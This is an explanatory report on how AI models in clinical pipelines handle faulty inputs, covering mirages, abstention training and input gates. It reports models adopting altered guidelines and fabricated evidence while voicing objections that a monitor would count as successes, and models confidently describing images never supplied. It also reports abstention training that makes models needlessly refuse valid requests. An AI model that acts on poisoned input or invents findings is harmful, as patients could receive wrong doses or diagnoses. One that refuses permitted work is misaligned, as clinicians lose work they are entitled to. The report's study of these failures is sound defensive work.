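Appeals to authority made models more likely to accept false claims, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. This matters in a hospital, where most of what a model reads comes from a professional or an official record. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* tested 21 models on pairs of clinical guidelines, one authentic and one altered, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of cases,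 compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They did worst on safety-critical changes such as wrong doses.

Some models object to false evidence but act on it anyway. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) gave fabricated evidence to four small models that answer questions about medical images. In one version of the test, a model rejected the evidence and kept its original answer in 915 conversations, but changed its answer later in 362 of them (40%). The share was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. In another 183 replies, a model rejected the evidence and changed its answer in the same message. A monitor that looked only for objections would have counted both groups as successes.

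Newer models do better on at least one test of false premises. BullshitBench contains 100 nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, a partial challenge or acceptance, according to Arena, a site that compares AI models. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted at least half of the nonsense before the third quarter of 2025, and that by the end of that year Anthropic's models were pushing back more than 70% of the time. Other companies' models improved more slowly. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* recorded 34 clear pushbacks and 39 partial challenges for the chat version of GPT-5.5, so it accepted the nonsense in the other 27 questions.

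Partial challenges, in which a model questions the premise and then answers, are hard to interpret for a medical pipeline. They may be fine in a conversation, where the user reads the whole reply, but they would not stop an automated order. None of these results cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4.

### Images that nobody supplied

Models can fail to notice even that an image is missing, as when a scan fails to upload. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories and gave the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They call it a mirage when a model confidently describes details of the absent image. On average, the models did this more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in evaluations, most models did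 it 90% to 100% of the time.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. Some replies reported a normal result or acknowledged that there was no image, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall. These were often serious, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore send a healthy patient for urgent care.

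Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal when a model fails to notice a missing image, because models can often guess the answer from the question. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six image benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

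*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part from each of its pictures and found that models often still reported the part as visible. The five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had identified the parts in 93% to 98% of the original pictures, so failure to recognise the objects doesn't explain the errors.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to training. A vision-language model learns to predict an answer A from a question Q and an image V. The best model that ignores the image has a slightly higher average loss than the best model that uses it:

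- extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

If the wording of a question about an image makes "yes" correct 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty about the answer (its entropy) is only 0.47 bits. The image can't add more information than that, so even reading every image perfectly would improve the loss by at most 0.47 bits, and training does little to make the model use the image. Training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in the loss affects how the model responds to them.

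### Teaching a model to decline

Prompting is the easiest approach. A prompt could tell the dosing model to check that the weight, unit and age are present and consistent, and to ask for a new weight instead of giving a dose if they are not. Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing when to abstain in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, could substantially increase abstention. Precision fell only slightly, so most of the added abstentions were appropriate.

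When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o that it could refuse, it rejected 31 of the 50 illogical drug requests, up from none. When they also reminded it to recall the relevant facts about the drugs, it rejected 47 and gave the correct reason. But they point out that this doesn't scale, because someone has to know in advance which facts to mention. Specifying which fact to check is close to writing a rule, and it gives up much of the advantage of using a model.

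Developers can also change the reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with an explicit reward c for answering "I don't know", and a sentence in each prompt that indicates how large c is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The model then does best by this rule:

- answer if p > c, and abstain if p < c, where p is the chance that its answer is right

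With c at 0.8, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports another way to improve abstention through the reward. This result fits the AbstentionBench finding that longer reasoning did not help.

An ordinary model may not follow such a threshold even when the prompt states it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with prompts that specified how confident a model should be before answering. Adding a line that named the reply to use for abstaining, and allowed no other format, raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but lowered it by less than one percentage point. A hospital could therefore use a prompt to make such a model more cautious,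 but not to control how confident it must be before answering.

Whether rewarding abstention works also depends on which answers the training counts as correct. If a child's weight is wrongly recorded as 44 kg and the answer key gives the dose as 660 mg, the model gets full reward for accepting the wrong weight. The training data have to include bad inputs, each paired with the right response.

Ahmed and colleagues did this for images with a two-stage method called TIDE. The model first learns to pick the correct set of images for a question from five candidates. It then receives each training question in four versions, with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field or a wrong image from another field, and learns to decline in the last three cases. The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four training runs.

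| What the model received | Error | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Another language model judged the responses, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it counted too many mirages. For all ten models that Ahmed and colleagues trained, wrong images from the same field were the hardest to catch. Even these images were easier to catch than a chest X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name, because they generally did not show what the question asked about.

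The experiments also test the claim that a model can catch errors nobody anticipated. Learning to decline transferred between subjects. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of ten subject areas out of the training, the model produced mirages in 9.0% of cases in that area, compared with 8.5% when training covered all ten. Chen and colleagues likewise found that training on drugs carried over to singers and writers.

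Training a model to notice one kind of fault did not reliably teach it to notice others. A model trained on blank images stopped producing mirages for them, but still did so for 91.6% of wrong images. Training the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images raised its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 77.3%, and training only on valid images raised it to 96.4%. Developers who fine-tune a model only on clean data could therefore make it less likely to notice bad inputs, even as its accuracy on good ones rises.

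### The cost of declining too often

A model can avoid answering bad inputs by refusing every question, so tests need to measure needless refusals as well as missed bad inputs. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) measures both. Each of its 194 multiple-choice questions appears once with the correct answer among the options and once without it. Declining to answer the first version counts as a false abstention, and choosing any option in the second counts as a false commitment.

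The balance between catching bad inputs and refusing good ones depends heavily on how rare bad inputs are. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 images to the Qwen model in the table, and ten are wrong images from the same field. TIDE would catch about one more of the ten than the original model does, but it would also decline about 147 of the 990 good images, up from about 26. If the ten images were blank instead, TIDE would catch about seven more, with the same number of needless refusals, but a simple file check could probably find blank images too.

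Prompts can make a model decline even more valid images. In a separate test of the original Qwen model, an instruction to abstain reduced mirages to 7.0% but made the model decline 38% of valid images. Requiring it to decide first whether the image supported the question reduced mirages to 0.8% but made it decline 71.4% of valid images.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their fine-tuned models still complied with reasonable requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 and Llama3-8B with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals. The figures are rough because there were only 20 requests, but a busy clinic would find it hard to accept a model that refuses a quarter or more of valid requests, and staff could soon start looking for ways around it.

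### Guessing rates and model updates

The most current figures on abstention come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. It penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The firm calls one of its measures the hallucination rate, although it is really a guessing rate:

- guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its guessing rate is 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in September. The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models are from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is from its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

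| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |

These rates measure how models handle gaps in their knowledge, not how they handle bad inputs, because the questions are valid. A model that readily admits it doesn't know an obscure fact might still accept a weight of 44 kg, because it can easily do the multiplication. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

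The table does show how quickly guessing rates can change between releases. GPT-6 Astra guessed far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's overall index within weeks of Argon's release. Its guessing rate was nearly three times Argon's, so a hospital that switched from Argon to Carbon because of the ranking would have got a model that guessed more.

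Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The share of valid images that the model declined varied by chance from 3.5% to 25.0%. A hospital that relies on a model to notice bad inputs would therefore have to repeat its tests after every update, using its own prompts and the kinds of error found in its records.

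## What can the pipeline check before the model runs?

The strongest argument for system-level checks is that a rule comparing a child's weight with their age gives the same result whichever model runs after it. A hospital can write the rule down, test it on thousands of past records and log which value caused each alarm without running the model. It also doesn't have to retest whether the rule flags a weight of 44 kg at age five when it replaces the dosing model, as it would if it relied on a language model to flag the weight.

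The argument is weaker for checks that depend on what the model can handle. Any dosing model needs patient weights in the right unit, but a new X-ray model may accept younger patients or a different image size, so the limits on age and image size have to change with the model.

*ML-On-Rails* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2024) puts the checks in a wrapper around the model. The wrapper first validates the input's format and quality, then tests for attacks and out-of-distribution data, and runs the model only if the input passes. Because the format is checked first, the later tests don't have to handle malformed input.

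### Missing values, units and ranges

The pipeline can first check that an input is complete and in the right format. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes an ordering system at Duke Children's Hospital that prompts for the patient's weight before a doctor can order any drug. In the design by Abdelkader and colleagues, an input that fails validation produces an error message naming the faulty field and giving the expected and received values, so the sender can correct the input.

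A completeness check can also cover how staff obtained a value. In one report from Bailey and colleagues, a heparin order automatically used the chart's estimated weight of 63 kg, but the patient weighed 58 kg. In 38 of the 47 reports of wrong estimates where both the estimated and actual weights were known, the estimate was off by more than 10%. A gate could therefore require a measured weight for drugs like heparin, except in emergencies.

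A plain range check catches values that are impossible for the patient group. Another of the reports describes an infusion pump set to 1.08 kg for a patient who weighed 108 kg, which any minimum weight for adults would have caught. The 44 kg entry needs a rule that also uses age:

1. Confirm that the record contains a weight, a unit, a date of birth and a sex.
2. Calculate the child's age and look up the usual weights for that age and sex.
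3. If the recorded weight is outside the limits, hold the record and request a new weight.

The Duke system warns staff when a weight is below the 3rd percentile or above the 97th. A modified z-score, described in *BIV cutoffs*, measures how extreme a value is. For weights above the median, it works like this:

- standard deviation above the median = (weight at z = +2 − median) ÷ 2
- modified z-score = (recorded weight − median) ÷ standard deviation above the median

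Suppose the chart gives five-year-olds a median weight of 18.5 kg and puts z = +2, about the 98th percentile, at 25 kg. The standard deviation is then 3.25 kg, and the 44 kg entry has a z-score of 7.8. A cutoff of 5, which *BIV cutoffs* uses in an example about weight for height, would flag it. The software can also divide 44 by 2.2. Because the result, 20 kg, is a normal weight for the age, the warning can suggest that the nurse may have entered pounds. But if the hospital set the cutoff at 8 to avoid alarms for very heavy children, the entry would pass.

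Confusion between pounds and kilograms is harder to catch in adults, whose weights vary more. Bailey and colleagues describe a 160-pound (73 kg) patient whose doctor entered 160 kg. The patient received too much of a clot-dissolving drug, bled into the chest and needed a breathing tube. Some adults weigh 160 kg, so a range wide enough to include them would not have caught the error.

### Agreement with other records

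Comparing fields can expose errors that a range check misses. In the *Data Table of Weight-for-stature Charts*, the 3rd and 97th percentiles of weight for a child 77 cm tall are 9.0 kg and 12.0 kg. A recorded weight of 25 kg, the wrong figure in Bokser's case, would be more than twice the 97th percentile for a toddler of that height.

The patient's own history gives a narrower range. Duke's system warns staff when a new weight differs from the last one by about 10%, a threshold that each care area can adjust. A 10% threshold suits a hospital stay of a few days, but a healthy five-year-old can gain that much in a year. *Automated data cleaning of paediatric anthropometric data from longitudinal electronic health records* (Phan, Borca and colleagues, 2020) allows for growth by fitting a line to measurements over time and looking for outliers.

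A mismatch doesn't show which value is wrong. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a ward weighed a patient at 39.8 kg after the emergency department had recorded 21.7 kg. A 10% rule would have flagged the ward's weight, which was the correct one. The patient's mother had already said that 21.7 kg didn't seem right.

Hospitals can build these comparisons on a large scale. *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* describes a medical centre that wrote more than 60,000 rules and found over 800,000 discrepancies in 1.46 million patient charts, including impossible temperatures and inconsistent dates of birth. That is more than one discrepancy for every two charts, and most of the work remains after they are found.

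### Whose weight is it?

The weight of 24 kg copied from another child's record passes every check that applies to it. Its modified z-score is only 1.7, below any workable limit, and on a first visit there is no earlier weight to compare it with under the 10% rule.

Catching this error requires a check on where the weight came from:

1. The nurse scans the child's wristband at the scale.
2. The scale sends the weight, the time and the child's identity number directly to the record.
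3. Before the dosing model runs, the gate confirms that the weight has the same identity number as the order and comes from this visit.

The check would reject the 24 kg entry because no scale had sent that weight for this child. Bailey and colleagues recommend sending weights directly from scales to records, although mainly to avoid copying errors. The check would also catch an error that matching names alone would miss. According to Relias Media's *Pediatric Corner*, stressed parents sometimes give the weight of one of their other children, so a nurse with the right record open can still enter a sibling's weight.

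This check would still miss a wrong weight from a faulty scale, because the identity number would be correct, and it would fail if the wristband were on the wrong child.

### Does the scan match its label?

Medical scans usually come as DICOM files, a standard format with tags for details such as the patient and the body part. A gate can compare the patient's name with the order and reject a scan labelled "knee" before it reaches a chest model. But staff sometimes enter the wrong tags. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*, report that a significant part of the outliers found during the creation of a public chest X-ray collection were wrongly tagged images of other body parts.

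A gate that reads only the tags would pass a knee X-ray labelled "chest", and the working model may not catch it either. Wollek and colleagues tested CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier, on X-rays of other body parts, and without an added detector it rejected none of them. Their model-level solution is to retrain the classifier. A system-level alternative is to add a separate classifier that identifies the body part from the image, so that the gate can hold any scan that doesn't match its label.

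### When is a simple gate enough?

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests how complex such a classifier has to be. Researchers at VUNO, which sells software for retinal images, used 61,143 images to compare two classifiers that separate standard colour photographs of the retina from all other images. The other images included chest X-rays, skin photographs and, as a harder test, other kinds of retinal image.

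The classical gate calculates 39 hand-picked features, such as how circular the visible area is and whether the corners are dark. Then 100 decision trees use those features to classify the image. The deep gate is ResNet-18, a neural network that learns its own features. Both scored a perfect AUROC of 1.000. The table shows the results at the lowest image resolution.

| | Classical gate | Deep gate |
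|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on internal images | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on external images | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Total time per image on an ordinary processor | 31 ms | 183 ms |
| Time without loading | 16 ms | 10 ms |

The classical gate was faster because the timings included loading the model for every image, which took up most of the deep gate's 183 ms. A server that kept both models in memory would lose little speed by using the deep gate. However, the classical gate also lets engineers see which features led it to reject an image.

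Only 597 of the 15,234 external images were standard retinal photographs, so a gate that rejected everything would be 96% accurate. At 99.9% accuracy, a gate makes about 15 errors, and if all of them were rejections of valid photographs, it would reject 2.5% of the valid ones. The study lists the same skin and colonoscopy collections in both its internal and external data, so the external test may not have included many new kinds of wrong image.

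Simple features don't work for every kind of scan. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) found that neither basic statistics, such as average brightness, nor measures of texture could separate chest X-rays from other medical images, but features from a neural network could. Simple features worked for retinal photographs partly because those images look distinctive, with a bright circle on a dark background. The VUNO researchers also trained their gate on thousands of wrong images, whereas Zamzmi and colleagues assumed that, for chest X-rays, developers would not know what the wrong images looked like. A simple gate is therefore a reasonable choice when valid images look distinctive and developers have examples of the wrong ones.

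Image quality needs a separate check, for example on resolution and contrast, because a photograph can be recognisable as retinal but too blurred to use. A threshold that works on a test set may reject many usable photographs in a busy clinic. The VUNO study also doesn't show how its gate would handle photographs from handheld cameras or smartphones.

### Limits on intended use

If a manufacturer offers an X-ray tool for adults only, the gate can calculate the patient's age from the date of birth and hold any child's X-ray. Detecting children from the image is much less reliable. The detector built by Zamzmi and colleagues caught 85.4% of children's chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 14.9% of adults' X-rays. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays were from children, the detector would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 146 X-rays from adults. The dates of birth would identify all 20 if they were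 present and correct.

The image still has some value as a second source for the patient's age. If the date of birth is an adult's but the image looks like a small child's, someone may have filed the X-ray under the wrong patient. But with so many false alarms, a hospital could hardly stop every X-ray that shows such a mismatch.

### Watching for drift

Some faults show up only in many inputs together, such as the worn scale that adds one kilogram to every child. Statistical process control, a method from manufacturing, looks for such changes by plotting a summary of the inputs over time on a control chart. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that the chart has to separate ordinary variation from variation with a special cause. The simplest rule sets limits around the baseline mean μ, using the standard deviation σ:

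- lower limit = μ − 3σ
- upper limit = μ + 3σ

Suppose a clinic calculates how far each child's weight is above or below the median for the child's age, then averages the results each day. Over several normal months, the daily averages have a mean of 0.6 kg and a standard deviation of 1.0 kg, so the limits are −2.4 and 3.6 kg. If the scale starts reading a kilogram too high, the typical daily average rises to 1.6 kg, well inside the limits. If the averages follow a bell curve, the chance of crossing the upper limit is about 2% a day, so the clinic would wait more than six weeks on average for an alarm.

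A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small shifts faster because it adds up the deviations. For upward shifts, the running total after day i is:

- S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ − k)

Here x_i is the day's average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often σ ÷ 2. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold, commonly 4σ. In the clinic, a typical day after the fault adds 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.5 kg, so the total passes 4 kg on the ninth day. False alarms are more frequent than with the three-sigma limits. With these settings and a chart for each direction, a healthy process would trigger one about every 170 days instead of every 370.

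Zamzmi and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, the US medical device regulator, applied both methods to medical images. They used a neural network to turn each image into features, then measured how similar those features were to the average features of the training images. They used three-sigma limits to flag single images. To test drift detection, they simulated 60 days with 100 images a day and, halfway through, raised the share of wrong images from at most 1% to between 2% and 5%.

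| Wrong images | Wrong images flagged | Correct images flagged | First CUSUM alarm after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices from the wrong angle | 98% | Over 10% | Two days |
| Scans other than chest X-rays | 98% | 1% | Same day |
| Children's chest X-rays | 85% | 15% | Within a day, but with false alarms before the change |

Three-sigma limits on the daily averages worked less well. For the CT slices, they gave an alarm on day 34, but most later days were back inside the limits. In an earlier version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), raising the CUSUM allowance k from 0.10 to 0.75 increased the delay for CT slices from two days to four.

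For scans of the wrong body part, checking each image is more useful than the drift chart. On a day with three wrong scans among 100, the three-sigma rule would probably catch all three and also flag about one correct X-ray. The chart adds more when individual inputs look normal or when checks on them are unreliable. The study used simulated streams with sudden changes, so it doesn't show how quickly CUSUM would detect the slower changes that occur in hospitals.

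An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. A shift that looks like an influx of children could come from a new scanner or a new clinic, so someone has to investigate. Hospitals can chart a model's outputs in the same way. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a model that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy, and found 93 outliers, 16 shifts and one gradual drift in six months.

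### Writing the conditions down as a contract

A model's documentation may list its input requirements, but people have to read and apply them. *MLGuard* (Wong, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a contract that software can enforce. A developer lists the conditions an input must meet and what should happen if it doesn't. MLGuard would then train any detectors the contract requires and generate a wrapper around the model. The paper's sample contract is for a model that detects epileptic seizures from recordings of brain activity.

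| Condition | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The recording has the required electrode layout and 256 samples per second | Comparison with a fixed format | Stop with an error |
| The recording resembles the training data | Out-of-distribution detector with a threshold of 95% | Log a warning |
| The model's output probabilities add up to 1 | Addition | Stop with an error |

The contract puts exact rules and uncertain judgements in one document, where an auditor can see both and spot weak choices. In the sample, for example, an unfamiliar recording only causes a log entry, so the model still runs. The condition on the output catches software faults, but it can miss a completely unsuitable recording because the probabilities can still add up to 1.

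A contract for the dosing model could require a weight in kilograms measured on a scale at this visit, a matching identity number and a modified z-score below 5. Existing tools can check formats and simple constraints. Wong and colleagues wanted to add the uncertain conditions and the responses, but their paper only presents a plan and doesn't test whether contracts prevent errors.

### Where the rules fail

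Rules cover only the errors that someone foresaw. The Duke team had built more than 2,300 sets of dosing conditions for 375 drugs by July 2009 and still considered it impractical to cover every case. When no set fits, the doctor enters the dose by hand and the system records the case for review.

Rules also go out of date. The growth charts from the CDC, the US public health agency, use data from children examined between the 1960s and 1994. American children have become heavier since then, so a weight limit at the charts' 97th percentile probably flags more than 3% of healthy children today. Duke reviews its dosing rules every two years, which helps only if the reviewers notice that the population has changed.

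Correct data from unusual patients is a harder problem. Percentile limits flag some correctly weighed children even when the chart is up to date, and the CDC notes that the extreme values its software flags are "not necessarily incorrect". *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* reports that one set of rules for height and weight made more mistakes with underweight and obese people, who may already be at higher risk of a wrong dose. It also gives prostate cancer in a patient recorded as female as an example of a discrepancy, but that record could be correct for a transgender woman.

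A wrong entry can even disable the rule that should catch it. Duke's system treats patients as children if they are under 14, or if they are under 18 and weigh less than 45 kg. A 15-year-old who weighs 40 kg (88 pounds) should count as a child. If a nurse enters the weight as 88 kg, the system would treat the patient as an adult, and the safeguards for children might not run. A safer design would use age alone to decide which rules apply.

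Evidence that these checks prevent harm is limited. After Duke introduced its system, reported harmful drug events fell from 3.8 to 2.2 per 1,000 patient days in children's intensive care, and from 1.6 to 0.9 in newborn intensive care. But the system also calculated doses and changed how doctors ordered drugs, and the figures come from voluntary reports, so they don't isolate the effect of the weight checks. The team noticed that doctors soon expected the computer to prevent any bad decision, and had to teach them to keep questioning the doses it recommended.

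## What should happen to a flagged case?

Once a gate has flagged the 44 kg entry, a hospital can choose among five ways for the software to handle the order.

| Response | What happens to the order | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the case | It stays locked until someone changes the weight | A false alarm stops treatment |
| Request a new input | The nurse weighs the child again | The second reading can repeat the fault |
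| Run with a warning | The doctor sees 660 mg and a note about the weight | The doctor may ignore the note |
| Send it to a person | A pharmacist decides whether the weight is right | The pharmacist may have only the same record |
| Fall back to a simpler procedure | Staff estimate the weight from the child's length | The estimate is rougher than a real weight |

Blocking a flagged case works well when the flag is right but can do harm when it is wrong. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of an alert that almost completely prevented clinicians from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Clinicians gave up the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers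 ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

Asking for a new input is often better while the source is still available. Weighing the child again takes a minute or two and supplies evidence that the record doesn't contain. It won't help if the scale is faulty or the problem is in the model. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a skin classifier trained only on pale skin, which might reject a good photograph of darker skin. The patient could retake the photograph many times without success. The developer could at least use a log of such rejections to find out what the training data lack.

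Sending a flagged case to a person is deferral. It becomes escalation when the hospital has decided in advance who receives the case, how long they have to respond, and what happens if nobody answers. If nobody answers, an order for a painkiller can wait, but delaying a drug that stops a seizure is also dangerous, so the default there should be the simpler procedure.

### When is a review worth its cost?

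C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, gave a rule for this choice in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The machine should reject a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review:

- reject if (1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review, where p is the chance that the machine's answer is right

If a hospital considers a wrong dose 100 times as bad as having a pharmacist check an order, the rule sends the pharmacist every order with more than a 1% chance of a wrong dose.

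The hospital has to include in p the chance that the weight itself is wrong. The dosing model is almost certain to multiply correctly, so if p reflects only the model's confidence in its arithmetic, the rule will never reject the 44 kg entry. If one flagged weight in eleven is wrong, p is at most about 91%, and the rule calls for a review.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review. In practice the reviewer can also be wrong, and the hundredth review of the day may be worse than the first.

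### Coverage, risk and the reviewer's accuracy

A model that answers some cases and rejects others performs selective prediction. Two numbers describe the result:

- coverage = cases the model answers ÷ all cases
- selective risk = errors among the answered cases ÷ answered cases

Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 80 wrong. It passes the 200 it is least sure about to a radiologist, and those include 56 of the errors. The model's coverage, the share of cases it still handles, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate on those cases, is 24 ÷ 800 = 3%, down from 8%. If it had picked the 200 at random, the risk would have stayed at about 8%.

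*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to set a confidence threshold that keeps selective risk, the error rate on the inputs a model answers, below a chosen limit. On ImageNet photographs, the method answered for almost 60% of the images and guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the true label would be missing from the model's top five guesses for at most 2% of those it answered. The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. This is a serious restriction here because many bad inputs come from a different source.

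A low selective risk also doesn't mean the hospital makes fewer errors overall. If the radiologist gets 10% of the 200 difficult X-rays wrong, total errors fall from 80 to 44, but at 30% they rise to 84, even though the hospital has paid for 200 reviews.

Learning to defer addresses this by modelling the reviewer as well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly*, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a training method with better theoretical guarantees in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If an error costs 1, the ideal rule is:

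- defer if the model's chance of error > the reviewer's chance of error + cost of a review

Suppose a hospital counts the burden of a radiologist's review as equal to a 5% chance of a misreading, and it has two X-rays. One is blurred, and the model has a 30% chance of misreading it while the radiologist has a 40% chance. The other shows an unusual disease, and the chances are 15% for the model and 2% for the radiologist. Chow's rule would send both to the radiologist, because the model's chance of misreading each one exceeds 5%. The rule above would send only the X-ray showing the unusual disease. For the blurred X-ray, taking a new image would probably work better than having either reader interpret the existing one. A hospital could extend the rule by estimating the expected loss from each of the five responses and choosing the response with the lowest.

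The system has to learn the reviewer's accuracy from past decisions, but bad inputs are rare, so it may have few examples. The reviewer's accuracy also depends on what they can see. For a false input like the 24 kg entry, sending the case to someone with separate evidence, such as a nurse with a scale, probably matters more than predicting precisely who is better at reading the record.

### CoDoC and a trial of AI triage

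The best-known medical example of this approach is CoDoC, a system from Google. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model and never processes the image. For each past case, it needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It learns the score ranges in which clinicians were more accurate than the model, and defers new cases in those ranges to a clinician.

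On past breast screening data from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. It did this without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial models tested. These results come from historical records, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if CoDoC sent them only the hard cases.

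CoDoC's simplicity makes it easy to add to a commercial product but limits what it can do about bad inputs. If an unsuitable image gets a score in a range where the model is usually right, CoDoC will accept the model's answer. This kind of deferral would fail with the surgical classifier that labelled unknown instruments "grasper" with 94% average confidence.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a related idea prospectively. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported on 80,033 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An AI system gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. In general, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This reduced readings by 44%, and screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group, compared with 203 in the standard reading group. Full results in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed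 that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 under standard reading, so fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers.

MASAI is good evidence that a model can direct radiologists' attention safely in a screening programme. It is weaker evidence for deferral, because its score measured the risk of cancer, not the risk that the model was wrong. A radiologist read every mammogram, so someone had a chance to notice a bad image whatever its score. CoDoC, by contrast, reduces clinicians' workload only by letting the model decide some cases alone.

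### When most flags are false

The share of flags that are real depends on the detector's sensitivity s, its false-alarm rate f and the share b of inputs that are bad:

- share of flags that are real = s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 50 of 10,000 weights are bad and the detector has 95% sensitivity. The table shows the expected results at two false-alarm rates.

| | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.5% false-alarm rate |
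|---|---|---|
| Real flags | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| False flags | 497.5 | 49.8 |
| All flags | 545 | 97.3 |
| Share of flags that are real | 9% | 49% |
| Bad weights missed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Review time at three minutes a flag | 27 hours | 5 hours |

If the false alarm rate falls tenfold, the reviewer finds an error in half of the flagged cases instead of one in eleven. But if the hospital improves its scales and only 5 of the 10,000 weights are bad, that share falls back to about one in eleven, even at the lower false alarm rate.

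If the hospital loosened the threshold to reach the 0.5% rate and sensitivity fell to 60%, the detector would miss 20 of the 50 bad weights. A quick second check can do better without changing the original threshold. Suppose the nurse reweighs every flagged child, which clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the true alarms. The pharmacist then receives about 95 cases, including 45 bad weights.

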